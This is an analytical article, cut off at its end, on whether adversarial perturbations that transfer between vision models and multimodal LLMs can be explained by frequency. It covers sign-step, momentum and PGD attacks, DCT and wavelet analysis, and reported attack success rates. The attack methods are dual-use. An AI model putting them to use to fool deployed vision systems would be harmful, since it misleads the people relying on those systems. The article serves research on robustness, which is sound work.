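# Adversarial transferability in the frequency domain

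## What does it mean to describe an adversarial perturbation by frequency?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output or a specific output the attacker has chosen. For a digital image, the perturbation is a grid of numbers, one for every colour value of every pixel, which the attacker adds to the image. A perturbation computed on one vision model often misleads others too, including models with different architectures and training data. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) called this the most intriguing fact about adversarial examples. Some researchers explain this transfer by frequency. They split the perturbation into slow and fast variation across the image and ask which part also misleads other models.

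### How the attack works

The attacker computes the perturbation using the gradients of one model, the surrogate, and then tries the perturbed image on a different model, the victim. The perturbation transfers if it succeeds on the victim. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017), a classifier f gives an image x its correct label y. An untargeted attack looks for a nearby image x\* that gets any wrong label, so that f(x\*) ≠ y. A targeted attack seeks one chosen label, which is much harder when the classifier has a thousand labels.

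The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test images on which the attack succeeds, and it depends heavily on the criterion for success. For a classifier, researchers compare labels. A multimodal large language model (MLLM), which takes images as well as text, answers in sentences, so they have to decide which answers count as a success. In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) had the attacked model describe both the perturbed image and the target image, and had another model score the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. On OpenAI's GPT-5.4, their attack reached an ASR of 75.4% with the success threshold at 0.3, 44.5% at 0.5 and 3.8% at 0.9.

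A pixel budget, written ε, is the most that any colour value may change. Image files usually store 256 brightness levels, so a budget of 16/255 allows sixteen steps up or down. In *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019) used 16/255 for untargeted attacks and 32/255 for targeted ones on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The limit is the same at every frequency. A faint tint over the whole sky and a pixel-by-pixel checkerboard use the same budget if they change colour values by the same amount, though people may well notice one and miss the other. Sharma and colleagues found that their low-frequency perturbations were visible at 16/255.

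To find the perturbation, the attacker computes the input gradient, which is the derivative of the loss with respect to each pixel. (The loss J is the number that training makes small; it is large when the model is wrong.) Goodfellow and colleagues then move every pixel by the full budget in the direction of its gradient's sign:

$$x^* = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(x, y)\right)$$

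This sign step ignores the size of each derivative, but it is the best possible choice if the loss is close to linear over such a short distance. Each pixel has its own limit, so each one raises the loss most by moving all the way to it. For example, if the gradient is (3, 1, 3, 1), the step adds ε to all four pixels and the linear estimate of the loss rises by 8ε. In a picture with n values and an average derivative of size m, the rise is εmn, so many tiny changes can add up to a large change in the loss. For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the chosen label and subtracts the step.

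Iterative attacks repeat the sign step with a smaller step size, computing a new gradient each time and keeping the total change within the budget. Momentum replaces the current gradient with a decaying sum of the gradients so far, so directions that recur outweigh those that appear only once. New attacks still build on these updates, including the one in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025).

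Dong and colleagues measured how iteration and momentum affect transfer. A single sign step computed on a surrogate, the image classifier Inception v3, fooled that model on 72.3% of test images and the related Inception v4 on 28.2%. Iteration raised success on v3 to 100% but lowered it on v4 to 22.8%. Adding momentum kept success on v3 at 100% and raised it on v4 to 48.8%. They interpret this as the iterated attack overfitting the surrogate. If so, part of the surrogate's gradient helps only against the surrogate. The frequency hypothesis proposes where in the spectrum this surrogate-specific component lies.

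### Splitting a signal into waves

The discrete cosine transform (DCT) is an invertible rewriting of a signal as a sum of cosine waves of rising frequency. For a row of N values, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, give it as

$$g[k] = \lambda_k \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x_n \cos\frac{(2n+1)k\pi}{2N}, \qquad \lambda_0 = \sqrt{1/N}, \quad \lambda_k = \sqrt{2/N} \text{ for } k \ge 1$$

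The index k counts half-waves along the row. At k = 0 the wave is flat, at k = 1 it falls once from one end to the other, and at k = N − 1 it changes sign at every step. The factors λ make the transform orthonormal, so the squared coefficients have the same sum as the squared original values. This sum is the signal's energy, and each frequency band, such as the lowest-frequency quarter of the components, contains a definite share of it.

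The gradient (3, 1, 3, 1) is the sum of an even part, (2, 2, 2, 2), and an alternating part, (1, −1, 1, −1). Their coefficients are:

| Signal | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even part (2, 2, 2, 2) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alternating part (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0 | 0.77 | 0 | 1.85 |
| Whole gradient (3, 1, 3, 1) | 4 | 0.77 | 0 | 1.85 |

The two parts therefore separate, with 80% of the energy in the constant part. But the alternating part is spread over two coefficients, because the fastest cosine (k = 3) has unequal heights at the four sample points (0.38, −0.92, 0.92, −0.38) and some of the k = 1 wave is needed to even them out. This affects low-pass filtering, which keeps slow variation and weakens or removes fast variation. Deleting the k = 3 coefficient here and transforming back gives about (2.5, 2.2, 1.8, 1.5), which replaces the alternation with a gentle slope that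 was not visible in the original.

For an image, one applies the same transform along the rows and then along the columns, separately for each colour channel. Each coefficient then has two indices, u and v, which give the number of half-waves across and down. The (0, 0) coefficient is proportional to the average of the whole grid. Filtering means multiplying the coefficients by a mask and then inverting the transform. Sharma and colleagues use masks of zeros and ones.

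The discrete Fourier transform does a similar job with complex waves:

$$X[k] = \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x_n\, e^{-2\pi i k n/N}$$

Each Fourier coefficient has a size and a phase, which is how far the wave is shifted along the row. With a scaling that preserves energy, (3, 1, 3, 1) becomes (4, 0, 2, 0). The alternation now occupies a single coefficient, at k = 2, the highest frequency that four samples can represent. The Fourier transform and the DCT also differ at the borders. The Fourier transform implicitly repeats the signal end to end, so a picture that is dark on the left and bright on the right has a sharp jump where the copies meet, which adds high frequencies. The DCT implicitly reflects the signal at each end, which removes the jump.

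### Why the bands of different papers do not match

Papers on this subject use "low" and "high" for regions of the spectrum that only partly overlap. One reason is that researchers transform areas of different sizes. Maiya and colleagues use the 64 components of an 8×8-pixel block, as in JPEG compression, number them along diagonals from 0 to 63, and call 0 to 32 low. Sharma and colleagues transform the full 299×299 image, and one of their low-frequency masks keeps only the 128×128 lowest-frequency components, about 18% of the total. Vertical stripes that make six half-waves in eight pixels fall in the low half of the block numbering, but they make about 224 half-waves across 299 pixels, so the full-image mask removes them. The block transform separates the slowest waves poorly, because a wave with fewer than about 37 half-waves across the image does not complete even one inside a block,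 and most of it ends up in the block averages.

The shape of the boundary matters too. A square corner, a diagonal and a circle cut the same grid of coefficients in different places. Yuan and colleagues measure frequency by distance from the (0, 0) coefficient,

$$d(u,v) = \frac{\sqrt{u^2+v^2}}{\sqrt{H^2+W^2}}$$

for a grid of H by W values. On a square image the fastest purely vertical stripes reach only about d = 0.71, and only patterns that alternate in both directions come near 1.

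Wavelets differ even more from a full-image DCT. A wavelet is a short wave with a position as well as a frequency, so a wavelet band can hold a high-frequency ripple in one corner of the picture and nothing elsewhere, where a full-image DCT would spread that ripple over many coefficients. *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) uses wavelet packets, which split the signal into a low-frequency half and a high-frequency half, split each half again, and so on. This gives categories such as the high-frequency components of low-frequency bands, which correspond to no single DCT band. The names can mislead. Splitting (3, 1, 3, 1) twice with the simplest wavelet, which takes sums and differences of neighbouring pairs, puts the alternation in the low-frequency half of the high-frequency half, although nothing in four samples can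 vary faster. This happens because the difference is the same for both pairs, so it looks constant at the second split.

Even within one transform, "low frequency" and "high frequency" are relative terms. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) call a perturbation high-frequency by comparison with natural images, which concentrate their energy in low frequencies. Image size also matters. Sharma and colleagues could not reproduce their ImageNet results on CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 pixels wide, and they attribute this to the lack of a rich spectrum in such small images.

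### What researchers transform

A bigger source of confusion is that the transform applies to any array of numbers, and papers apply it to at least four.

- **The image.** High frequency here means edges, fine texture and grain. Maiya and colleagues delete bands from training images to find out which ones a classifier needs.
- **The perturbation.** High frequency means that neighbouring pixels move in different directions, whatever the picture underneath looks like. A perturbation can be fast on a smooth sky and slow on a gravel path. This is the array that Sharma and colleagues mask.
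- **The input gradient.** Its entries are sensitivities. High frequency means that the loss reacts very differently to one pixel and to the next. A gradient becomes a change to the picture only after the sign step, which alters its spectrum again.
- **The patch features inside a vision transformer.** This kind of network cuts the picture into square patches and represents each by a vector of numbers. Yuan and colleagues apply the DCT along the ordered list of patches, so that frequency means how fast the vectors vary from one patch to the next in the list, which is a different thing from variation between pixels.

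Yuan and colleagues use the last two spectra in one method, weakening the high frequencies of the input gradient and concentrating on the high frequencies of the patch features. These choices don't contradict each other, because the two spectra belong to different arrays. For the same reason, a finding about one spectrum is not evidence about the other.

### The hypothesis

Suppose that one could write the surrogate's gradient as a sum of a shared part, which also raises the loss of other models, and the surrogate-specific component. The frequency explanation then makes two claims about the spectrum of the input gradient:

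- *The high-frequency claim:* surrogate-specific components lie mainly in high frequencies.
- *The low-frequency claim:* the directions that models share lie mainly in low frequencies.

Yuan and colleagues claim both that the surrogate-specific component of a perturbation is high-frequency and that the component shared across models is low-frequency. People tend to treat these as one claim, but either could hold without the other. If the surrogate-specific component were all high-frequency but the shared component were spread evenly over the spectrum, a low-pass filter would remove the surrogate-specific component and much of the shared one. If the shared component were all low-frequency but the surrogate-specific component were spread evenly, the filter would preserve the shared component but leave much of the surrogate-specific one. The split also depends on which other models are considered,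 since a direction that is useless against one victim may work on another whose architecture is closer to the surrogate's.

Yuan and colleagues offer thin support for the high-frequency claim before their own experiments. They attribute it to a prior analysis, citing a 2025 article, *Frequency-based Comprehensive Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models*. Prompt learning is a way of adapting a model to a new task, so the article is at best an indirect source for a claim about adversarial gradients.

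A higher ASR after low-pass filtering also doesn't show that the surrogate-specific component is mostly in the high frequencies. Suppose that 40% of this component and 10% of the shared part were in the high frequencies. Removing those frequencies could well improve transfer, even though most of the surrogate-specific component would be in the low frequencies.

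## Are adversarial perturbations mainly high-frequency?

For several years, most researchers assumed that adversarial perturbations were mainly high-frequency. People cannot see a perturbation with a small pixel budget, which suggested fine grain rather than broad shading. Early defences seemed to support this assumption, because Gaussian blur and JPEG compression both had some initial success against adversarial examples and both work roughly as low-pass filters. Blur averages each pixel with its neighbours, while JPEG stores the high-frequency components of each block coarsely or drops them.

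In 2021 Maiya and colleagues argued that it is a post hoc fallacy to conclude that perturbations are high-frequency because defences that remove high frequencies work. They point out that the opposite test is uninformative, because removing low frequencies also removes most of what connects the image to its label, so accuracy falls whether or not the image was perturbed. They add that most of the early experiments used CIFAR-10, and that the defences looked much weaker on larger datasets.

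If blurring weakens a perturbation, this shows that the attacker didn't prepare for blurring, not that low-frequency perturbations fail. In 2019 Yin and colleagues added one Fourier wave at a time to test images, always with the same total size, and recorded how often the classifier went wrong. A normally trained CIFAR-10 model was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. An attacker who knows about a filter can therefore search among the frequencies it lets through, which is how Yin and colleagues explain the failure of JPEG defences.

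They also found a reason why classifiers respond to high frequencies at all, which is that these frequencies contain information useful for classification. They trained an ImageNet classifier on images filtered to keep only high frequencies. People can hardly see what remains, but the classifier reached 50% accuracy.

### A flat spectrum

Yin and colleagues then measured the perturbations themselves. They ran projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard iterated form of the sign step, on every test image. They kept the images that the model then got wrong and averaged the size of each Fourier coefficient of the perturbation. For the normally trained model, the coefficients were about the same size at every frequency, as in white noise. For a model that had undergone adversarial training, which means training on adversarial examples, more of the energy was at low frequencies, and the spectrum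 resembled that of natural images.

Whether a perturbation with a flat spectrum counts as "mainly high-frequency" depends on the comparison. It has a larger share of its energy at high frequencies than a natural image does. Most of its energy is also at high frequencies, but only because an image has more high-frequency coefficients, and a typical one is no larger than a typical low-frequency coefficient. For example, if "low" means below half the maximum frequency on both axes, only a quarter of the coefficients are low-frequency, so 75% of the perturbation's energy is high-frequency.

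### Differences between datasets

Maiya and colleagues found that whether adversarial perturbations are mainly high-frequency depends on the dataset. They attacked ResNet-18 classifiers with PGD and computed the gradient of the model's highest class score with respect to the perturbation. They took the DCT of this gradient and averaged it over the validation set. High frequencies dominated on CIFAR-10, but low to middle frequencies dominated on ImageNet and TinyImageNet (a reduced version with 64×64-pixel images), even without adversarial training.

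Their second experiment restricted each attack to one of the 64 block frequencies by masking out the other 63 frequencies of the gradient at each step, before taking the sign. They compared the model's accuracy under the 64 attacks. On CIFAR-10, high-frequency attacks did more damage to the normally trained model, and low-frequency attacks did more to the adversarially trained model. On the other two datasets, the trend across frequencies was the same for both kinds of model, and adversarial training raised accuracy under attack at every frequency. The restriction is not strict because, as they note, taking the sign puts some energy back into frequencies that the mask had removed.

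In a third experiment, the researchers divided the images' 64 frequencies into four equal bands. They trained classifiers on images with a share of one band randomly deleted, then tested them on intact images. They used nine deletion rates for each band, which gave 36 models per dataset. Deleting 90% of the lowest band lowered accuracy by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on TinyImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. Deleting most of the highest band had little or no effect except on CIFAR-10. This is only indirect evidence about perturbations, but it fits the other two experiments.

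Small images don't force a model to rely on high frequencies, so the size of CIFAR-10 images may not explain the difference. When Maiya and colleagues shrank the ImageNet and TinyImageNet images and retrained their models, the models behaved much as before. In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) also found that classifiers trained on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers the same size as CIFAR-10 images, are most sensitive to low frequencies.

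### Differences between models

Krishnamachari and colleagues define Fourier sensitivity from the input gradient of the loss. They average the gradient over the three colour channels and take its Fourier transform F. Then they group the coefficients into rings by their distance r from the zero frequency, rounded to a whole number. The sensitivity at ring k is that ring's share of the total power:

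$$P_k = \frac{\sum_{r(u,v)=k} |F(u,v)|^2}{\sum_{r(u,v)\ge 1} |F(u,v)|^2}$$

The measure excludes the constant component, at r = 0. It works because the Fourier transform, suitably scaled, preserves lengths. By the chain rule, the transform of the gradient is then the gradient with respect to the Fourier coefficients, so F(u,v) shows how the loss responds to a small change in the wave at frequency (u,v).

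They averaged P over 1,000 validation images for each model. Standard CIFAR-10 models were most sensitive to high frequencies. Standard ImageNet models were sensitive to a wide range with a peak in the middle, although elsewhere the paper places the peak at medium and high frequencies. Adversarially trained models were most sensitive to low frequencies on every dataset. Sensitivity also varied with architecture. Among standard ImageNet models, InceptionV3 was more sensitive to low frequencies and a vision transformer to middle and high ones.

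The spectra of PGD perturbations closely followed these curves. This match was almost guaranteed because the comparison limited each perturbation's total length instead of the change at each pixel. Under that limit, each PGD step follows the gradient itself rather than its sign.

Their stronger evidence comes from changing the model. They added a term to the training loss that penalises the share of power outside a chosen band, and the perturbations' frequencies shifted with the model's sensitivity. Attacks on models pushed towards middle frequencies had spectra concentrated there. The images were the same, so the dataset alone does not determine the spectrum. Models can differ in this way without losing much accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the standard model had 94.9% accuracy on clean images and a model pushed towards high frequencies had 93.5%, though one pushed towards low frequencies fell to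 87.1%.

In *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained ResNet-18 classifiers on low-pass-filtered images and averaged the spectra of PGD perturbations over 2,000 test images. On CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, the energy was concentrated in a central square, matching the shape of the filter. These classifiers relied on low frequencies, as adversarially trained ones do, but they were not robust. On CIFAR-10, the filtered model's accuracy fell from 92.0% to 0.05% under attack, compared with a fall from 82.0% to 51.7% for the adversarially trained model. So the shift towards low frequencies can't be the whole reason adversarial training works.

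### Do the ImageNet results conflict?

Maiya and colleagues found that adversarial perturbations on ImageNet are mainly at low to middle frequencies, whereas Krishnamachari and colleagues found that perturbations peak at middle or higher frequencies. Most of this disagreement seems to come from differences in how they measure.

Differences in how the studies name frequency bands explain much of their apparent disagreement. Krishnamachari and colleagues divide the frequency radius into thirds. On a 224-pixel image, their middle third runs from about 37 to 75 full waves across the picture, or 2.7 to 5.3 half-waves in eight pixels. Maiya and colleagues number the components of an 8×8 block, and every component in this range has a number between 6 and 32. Krishnamachari's middle band therefore falls within Maiya's low half, which runs from 0 to 32 and even includes vertical stripes that change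 sign at every pixel (number 28).

The two studies also combine the power differently. Krishnamachari and colleagues sum over each ring, and a ring of radius k contains about 2πk coefficients. If the average power per coefficient is proportional to e^(−k/50), for example, the ring total is proportional to k·e^(−k/50), which rises until k = 50 and then falls. A model that responds most strongly to the lowest frequencies would therefore appear to peak in the mid-range. Maiya and colleagues show averages for individual coefficients. They display these with histogram equalisation, which preserves the order of the values but not their ratios, so their picture doesn't show how much stronger the low frequencies are.

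Finally, they take gradients of different quantities. For a classifier with class scores z_j and predicted probabilities p_j, the gradient of the usual loss is

$$\nabla_x J = \sum_j (p_j - y_j)\, \nabla_x z_j$$

where y_j is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The weights p_j − y_j sum to zero, so any pattern that raises all scores equally cancels out. It doesn't cancel in the gradient of the highest score alone. If slow changes such as overall brightness move many scores together, the measure based on the highest score will contain more low-frequency power. This is a possible cause and not a measured one.

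On ResNet-18, the architecture that both studies tested, Krishnamachari and colleagues found that sensitivity extends across the spectrum and tapers off at high frequencies, which is compatible with the low-to-middle result.

### The wavelet-packet result

In 2024 Zhang and colleagues compared each clean image with its adversarial version, band by band, using cosine similarity. This is 1 if the coefficients in a band keep their proportions and lower if the perturbation changes them. They averaged the results over CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, four classifier architectures and two attacks (a single sign step and PGD). After one split, the similarity was 0.999 in the low-frequency half (a) and 0.783 in the high-frequency half (d). After three splits, it was lowest in the bands labelled daa and dad.

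The paper describes this finding in two incompatible ways. The abstract says the perturbations lie in the high-frequency components of low-frequency bands, while the conclusion says they lie in the lower-frequency components of high-frequency bands. The reported similarities fit the conclusion better. A band's similarity should be close to those of the two bands it splits into. If we read each label from left to right as a series of splits, every band's value lies between those of its two sub-bands. For example, the value for da (0.676) lies between those for daa (0.647) and dad (0.692). On this reading, daa and dad both come from the high-frequency half.

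But wavelet names are misleading here too. After a high-pass split the order of frequencies is reversed, so the "low" part of the high half contains the fastest variation of all, as happened with the alternating signal (3, 1, 3, 1). If one puts the eight bands in order of actual frequency, the averages fall at every step:

| Slowest to fastest | aaa | aad | add | ada | dda | ddd | dad | daa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
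| Similarity | 0.9996 | 0.9713 | 0.9385 | 0.8994 | 0.8506 | 0.7702 | 0.6915 | 0.6473 |

The perturbation changes higher-frequency bands more. Zhang and colleagues call their pattern counterintuitive, but it is simple when the bands are ordered by frequency. Even a perturbation with equal energy in every band would produce it. If an image has energy A in some band and an unrelated perturbation adds energy n, the similarity between the original and perturbed bands is about √(A/(A+n)). With n = 1, it is 0.9995 for A = 1,000 and 0.71 for A = 1. Natural images have little energy in high-frequency bands, so the similarity falls there even if n is the same everywhere. The result therefore agrees with the flat spectrum reported in 2019 and doesn't require the perturbation's energy to be concentrated at high frequencies.

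### Vision transformers and CLIP

Studies from 2025 and 2026 extend these measurements to newer models, and their results also vary. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports PGD spectra on ImageNet for ViT-B/16, a common vision transformer. The standard ViT-B/16 depended less on high frequencies than the standard CIFAR-10 model did. Its spectrum was stronger in the middle frequencies than those of an adversarially trained ViT-B/16 and a classifier built on a diffusion model's features.

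*Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) measures effect instead of energy by filtering adversarial examples and feeding them back to the model. On CIFAR-10, three vision transformers lost accuracy already at low and middle frequencies, unlike convolutional networks. The pattern was similar across four attack methods. The transformer result seems to conflict with the middle-to-high-frequency sensitivity that Krishnamachari and colleagues found for a transformer, but the two studies used different datasets and measures.

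CLIP consists of an image encoder, which many MLLMs also use, and a text encoder. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) reports that perturbations against CLIP tend towards middle and high frequencies. Low-frequency perturbations needed a budget of about 16/255 to do as much damage as high-frequency ones did at 2/255, which explains why an attack with a tight budget would end up at higher frequencies.

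*Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) seems to conflict with this result. It applies PGD to vision-language models with a budget of 8/255 on 400 samples, and projects the perturbation into a chosen frequency band at every step. Low-frequency, high-frequency and unrestricted attacks were all highly effective. Both results can be right, because success rates don't show which band is more efficient when the budget is large enough for attacks in either band to succeed.

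The attack method also affects the spectrum, as Yin and colleagues had warned. In *TESSER* (2025), an attack computed on vision transformers, a smoothing step reduced the "high-frequency energy ratio" to about 45–47%. This ratio uses the logarithms of the coefficients' magnitudes, which shrinks the gap between large and small coefficients, so it isn't a true share of energy and can't be compared with the 75% for a flat spectrum.

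### What a spectrum can say about transfer

Nearly all of these measurements concern the surrogate, but transfer also depends on the victim. Let δ̂[k] be the DCT coefficients of the perturbation and ĝ[k] those of the victim's input gradient. For a small perturbation, the victim's loss changes by about

$$\Delta J_{\text{victim}} \approx \sum_k \hat{g}[k]\, \hat{\delta}[k]$$

A perturbation's spectrum gives the square of each coefficient δ̂[k] but not its sign, and it contains nothing about the victim, so it can't show which frequencies cause the transfer. For example, if 90% of a perturbation's energy is in high frequencies but its signs there match those of the victim's gradient only as often as expected by chance, the high-frequency contributions roughly cancel. If the signs match well in the remaining 10%, nearly all the transfer comes from those lower frequencies. Another perturbation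 could have the same spectrum but transfer mainly through high frequencies, if its signs matched well there and only by chance elsewhere.

Energy and effect can come apart even on a single model. Huang and colleagues filtered finished perturbations and added only the slow or only the fast part to clean images, keeping equal numbers of coefficients. On CIFAR-10 the fast part did more damage. On CIFAR-100 the slow part did, although Krishnamachari and colleagues found CIFAR-100 models to be most sensitive to high frequencies, as CIFAR-10 models are. (The architectures differed, and the two parts need not have had equal energy.)

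Zhang and colleagues found in their wavelet analysis that ordinary attacks changed the lowest-frequency band, aaa, least, with a similarity of 0.9996. They built on this analysis to design an attack that queries the victim model repeatedly instead of using a surrogate. When they confined this attack to a single band, aaa gave the highest attack success rate, 95.5%, compared with 63.7% for daa and 82.2% for dad.

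*Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) uses spectra to explain why its perturbations transfer well. The attack passes them through the decoder of an image generator, and their energy is concentrated near zero frequency, while attacks that work directly on pixels leave more energy at high frequencies. The spectra show that the decoder produces smooth perturbations, but it also changes their shape and position in the image, and any of these changes could have improved transfer. To find out whether the low frequencies are responsible, one would have to separate the perturbation into frequency bands, scale them to the same budget and test each one on the victim model.

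## Why do input gradients contain patterns peculiar to one model?

The way image classifiers shrink their data is a common explanation for high frequencies in the surrogate's gradient that don't help against other models. Most convolutional networks halve the width and height of their feature maps (the grids of values that each layer passes on) several times between the image and the output. Backpropagation, which computes the input gradient, goes through the layers in reverse, so each halving becomes a doubling and the gradient for one position is distributed among four. Max-pooling, average-pooling and strided convolution distribute it differently, and some of these leave a fine pattern in the gradient.

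### Pooling

A max-pooling layer replaces each 2×2 block of values with the largest one. The other three values don't affect the output, so their gradient is zero and the largest value gets all of it. An average-pooling layer outputs the mean of the block, so each value gets a quarter. If the incoming gradient is 1, the two layers pass back

$$\text{max: } \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{average: } \begin{pmatrix} 1/4 & 1/4 \\ 1/4 & 1/4 \end{pmatrix}$$

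The DCT of the first block has four coefficients, all equal to 1/2. Only one of them is the constant component, so three quarters of the block's energy lies outside it. The second block has the same constant component and nothing else. Average-pooling therefore gives the gradient that one would get by low-pass filtering the max-pooling gradient separately in each block. (Neighbouring blocks can still differ, so some variation remains at their borders.)

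Max-pooling makes the gradient sparse by passing it only to the position of the largest value in each block. That position depends on the image and on what the network has learned, so it changes from block to block and the resulting pattern isn't a regular grid. The pattern is therefore only partly a gradient artefact in the strict sense of a pattern produced by the network's operations rather than by image content.

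### Strided convolution

A convolution slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across its input and computes a weighted sum at each stop. With a stride of 2 it moves two pixels at a time. Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), in *Smooth Deep Saliency*, give a simple example with a 16×16 image of ones and the kernel

$$k = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

They add up all the outputs and differentiate the total with respect to each pixel. The kernel's positions don't overlap, so each pixel is multiplied by exactly one of the four weights, and that weight is its gradient. The full gradient is therefore the kernel repeated 64 times, with −1 at one pixel in every four. Again, three quarters of the energy is outside the constant component. Because convolution is linear, any other image would give the same gradient, so the pattern is an artefact in the strict sense.

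With a stride of 1, all four weights would apply to every pixel away from the border, so each of these pixels would have a gradient of 2. One of the remedies that Herdt and colleagues tested imitates this by averaging four copies of the gradient, shifted by zero or one pixel in each direction. In the example, this gives 1/2 everywhere.

Larger kernels add a second source of unevenness. When a 3×3 kernel moves two pixels at a time, its successive positions overlap, and a pixel may be multiplied by one, two or four weights. The gradient then has a repeating pattern even if all nine weights are equal. *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) described such patterns in networks that generate images using transposed convolutions, which enlarge a feature map. The backward pass of an ordinary convolution is a transposed convolution, so the same patterns can appear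 in gradients. The paper also reported that networks often learn weights that cause similar artefacts even when the kernels overlap evenly.

### Measurements across layers

*Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2024) measured these effects in trained classifiers, though its aim was to explain classifiers rather than attack them. An attribution map scores how much each pixel contributed to a classifier's decision. White-box methods compute the scores from gradients, while black-box methods alter parts of the image and record how the output changes. Averaged over 1,000 images, the white-box maps had more high-frequency power than the black-box maps, and the paper traced the excess to the gradient itself.

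They then followed the gradient backwards through ResNet50 and VGG16, two convolutional networks, and computed its spectrum at every layer. High-frequency power jumped at each max-pooling layer. Untrained networks showed much the same profile, so training isn't needed to produce the jumps. When they replaced max-pooling with average-pooling, high-frequency power fell.

The ResNet50 comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pooling, because the researchers also replaced the network's strided convolutions. VGG16 is a better test, since it shrinks its feature maps by pooling alone. In that network, average-pooling reduced high-frequency power below the level found after the convolution layers. Max-pooling added less high-frequency power with a stride of 1 than with a stride of 2, but increasing the stride from 2 to 4 made little further difference.

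These spectra describe frequencies on each layer's own grid, and a high frequency on a small grid can be a low frequency in the input image. For example, a ResNet50 reduces a 224×224 image to a 14×14 feature map after four halvings. A gradient that changes sign from each cell to the next has the highest frequency this map can hold, but it completes only seven cycles across the image. That is well within the lowest third of the frequency range as Krishnamachari and colleagues divide it. Only the downsampling step nearest the input leaves a pattern that repeats every two pixels. Downsampling artefacts can therefore affect both low and high frequencies of the input gradient.

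### Are the high frequencies noise?

Muzellec and colleagues conclude that the high frequencies of the gradient are uninformative and can be treated as noise. Their evidence is the linear approximation

$$f(x+\varepsilon) \approx f(x) + \varepsilon \cdot \nabla_x f(x)$$

When the gradient was replaced with a low-pass-filtered version, the prediction error stayed close to that of the full gradient, even when only very low frequencies were kept. The error was much larger with a gradient of zeros, a gradient with its pixels shuffled, or random noise. The results for a vision transformer and for ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, were similar.

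This is good evidence that a filtered gradient describes the model's local behaviour well, but only for the kinds of change tested. Suppose a filter replaces each value in the earlier gradient, (3, 1, 3, 1), with the average, giving (2, 2, 2, 2). If all four pixels rise by e, both gradients predict a change of 8e. If the pixels change by (e, −e, e, −e), the full gradient predicts a change of 4e and the filtered one predicts no change. An attacker chooses the perturbation to match the gradient, including its high-frequency part, so a filtered gradient could be accurate in most directions and still be wrong in the direction the attacker chooses.

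The researchers used their finding to build FORGrad, which low-pass filters the gradient before a white-box attribution method uses it. For each network and attribution method, they chose the cut-off that maximised faithfulness. This score is high if the model's prediction recovers quickly when the map's highest-ranked pixels are restored and breaks down quickly when they are deleted. On ResNet50, filtering raised the faithfulness of the plain gradient map from 0.18 to 0.28 and that of SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, from 0.23 to 0.37, but VarGrad's fell from 0.36 to 0.35. The best cut-off varied between architectures, so a single boundary is unlikely to separate signal from noise in every model.

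Faithfulness involves only one model, so FORGrad's success isn't evidence about transfer. Part of the surrogate's gradient might fail to help against a victim because it corresponds to a change that only the surrogate responds to. It may also be of little use even against the surrogate, because the derivative is accurate only for tiny changes and the attack takes a larger step.

Max-pooling can cause the second problem. Suppose that the two largest values in a block are 0.50 and 0.49. Lowering the first by 0.1 lowers the output by only 0.01, because the second value becomes the largest. The gradient is 1 for the first value and 0 for the others, so extrapolating from it would give a fall of 0.1.

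Strided convolution is linear, so its derivative holds for steps of any size. Herdt and colleagues replaced all but the first strided convolution in their networks with smoother downsampling trained to reproduce the original layers' outputs. Accuracy on ImageNet hardly changed (from 76.15% to 76.05% for a ResNet50), but gradient maps at hidden layers had less checkerboard noise. So two networks can give nearly the same answers on ordinary photographs and still have gradients with different textures.

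This result seems to support calling the pattern noise, but another result from Herdt and colleagues is evidence against it. On the deletion half of the faithfulness test, the smoother ImageNet networks did 11.8% worse on average than the originals when the attribution method was DeepLift. Herdt and colleagues suggest that the original networks rely on fewer pixels because strided convolution makes some pixels count more than others. If they are right, the checkerboard reflects a real weakness of the network, which an attacker could exploit.

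### Patch grids in vision transformers

Vision transformers usually have no pooling layers between the image and their final features. Muzellec and colleagues found that FORGrad helped a vision transformer less than it helped convolutional networks. They attribute this to the transformer's smoother gradients and its lack of max-pooling and striding.

But a standard vision transformer does have one large stride. ViT-B/16 multiplies each 16×16-pixel patch by the same weights, which is equivalent to a convolution with a 16×16 kernel and a stride of 16. As in the checkerboard example, a pixel's gradient depends on its position within the patch. We would therefore expect a pattern that repeats every 16 pixels, or sudden changes at the patch borders. The slowest wave in such a pattern would complete 14 cycles across a 224-pixel image, which is again a low frequency.

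The strength of this pattern is still an open question. Muzellec and colleagues suggest that a different phenomenon may be at work in transformers and leave it to future research, while Herdt and colleagues tested only convolutional networks. *Season* (Wang, Gao and Xu, 2026) reports that the ratio of high- to low-frequency energy in the gradient is 1.75 for a ResNet-50 and 0.88 for ViT-B/16, so about 64% and 47% of the energy is high-frequency by their division of the frequencies. These totals don't show how strong the pattern is, because a patch grid could contribute to either part.

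### Changing the backward pass

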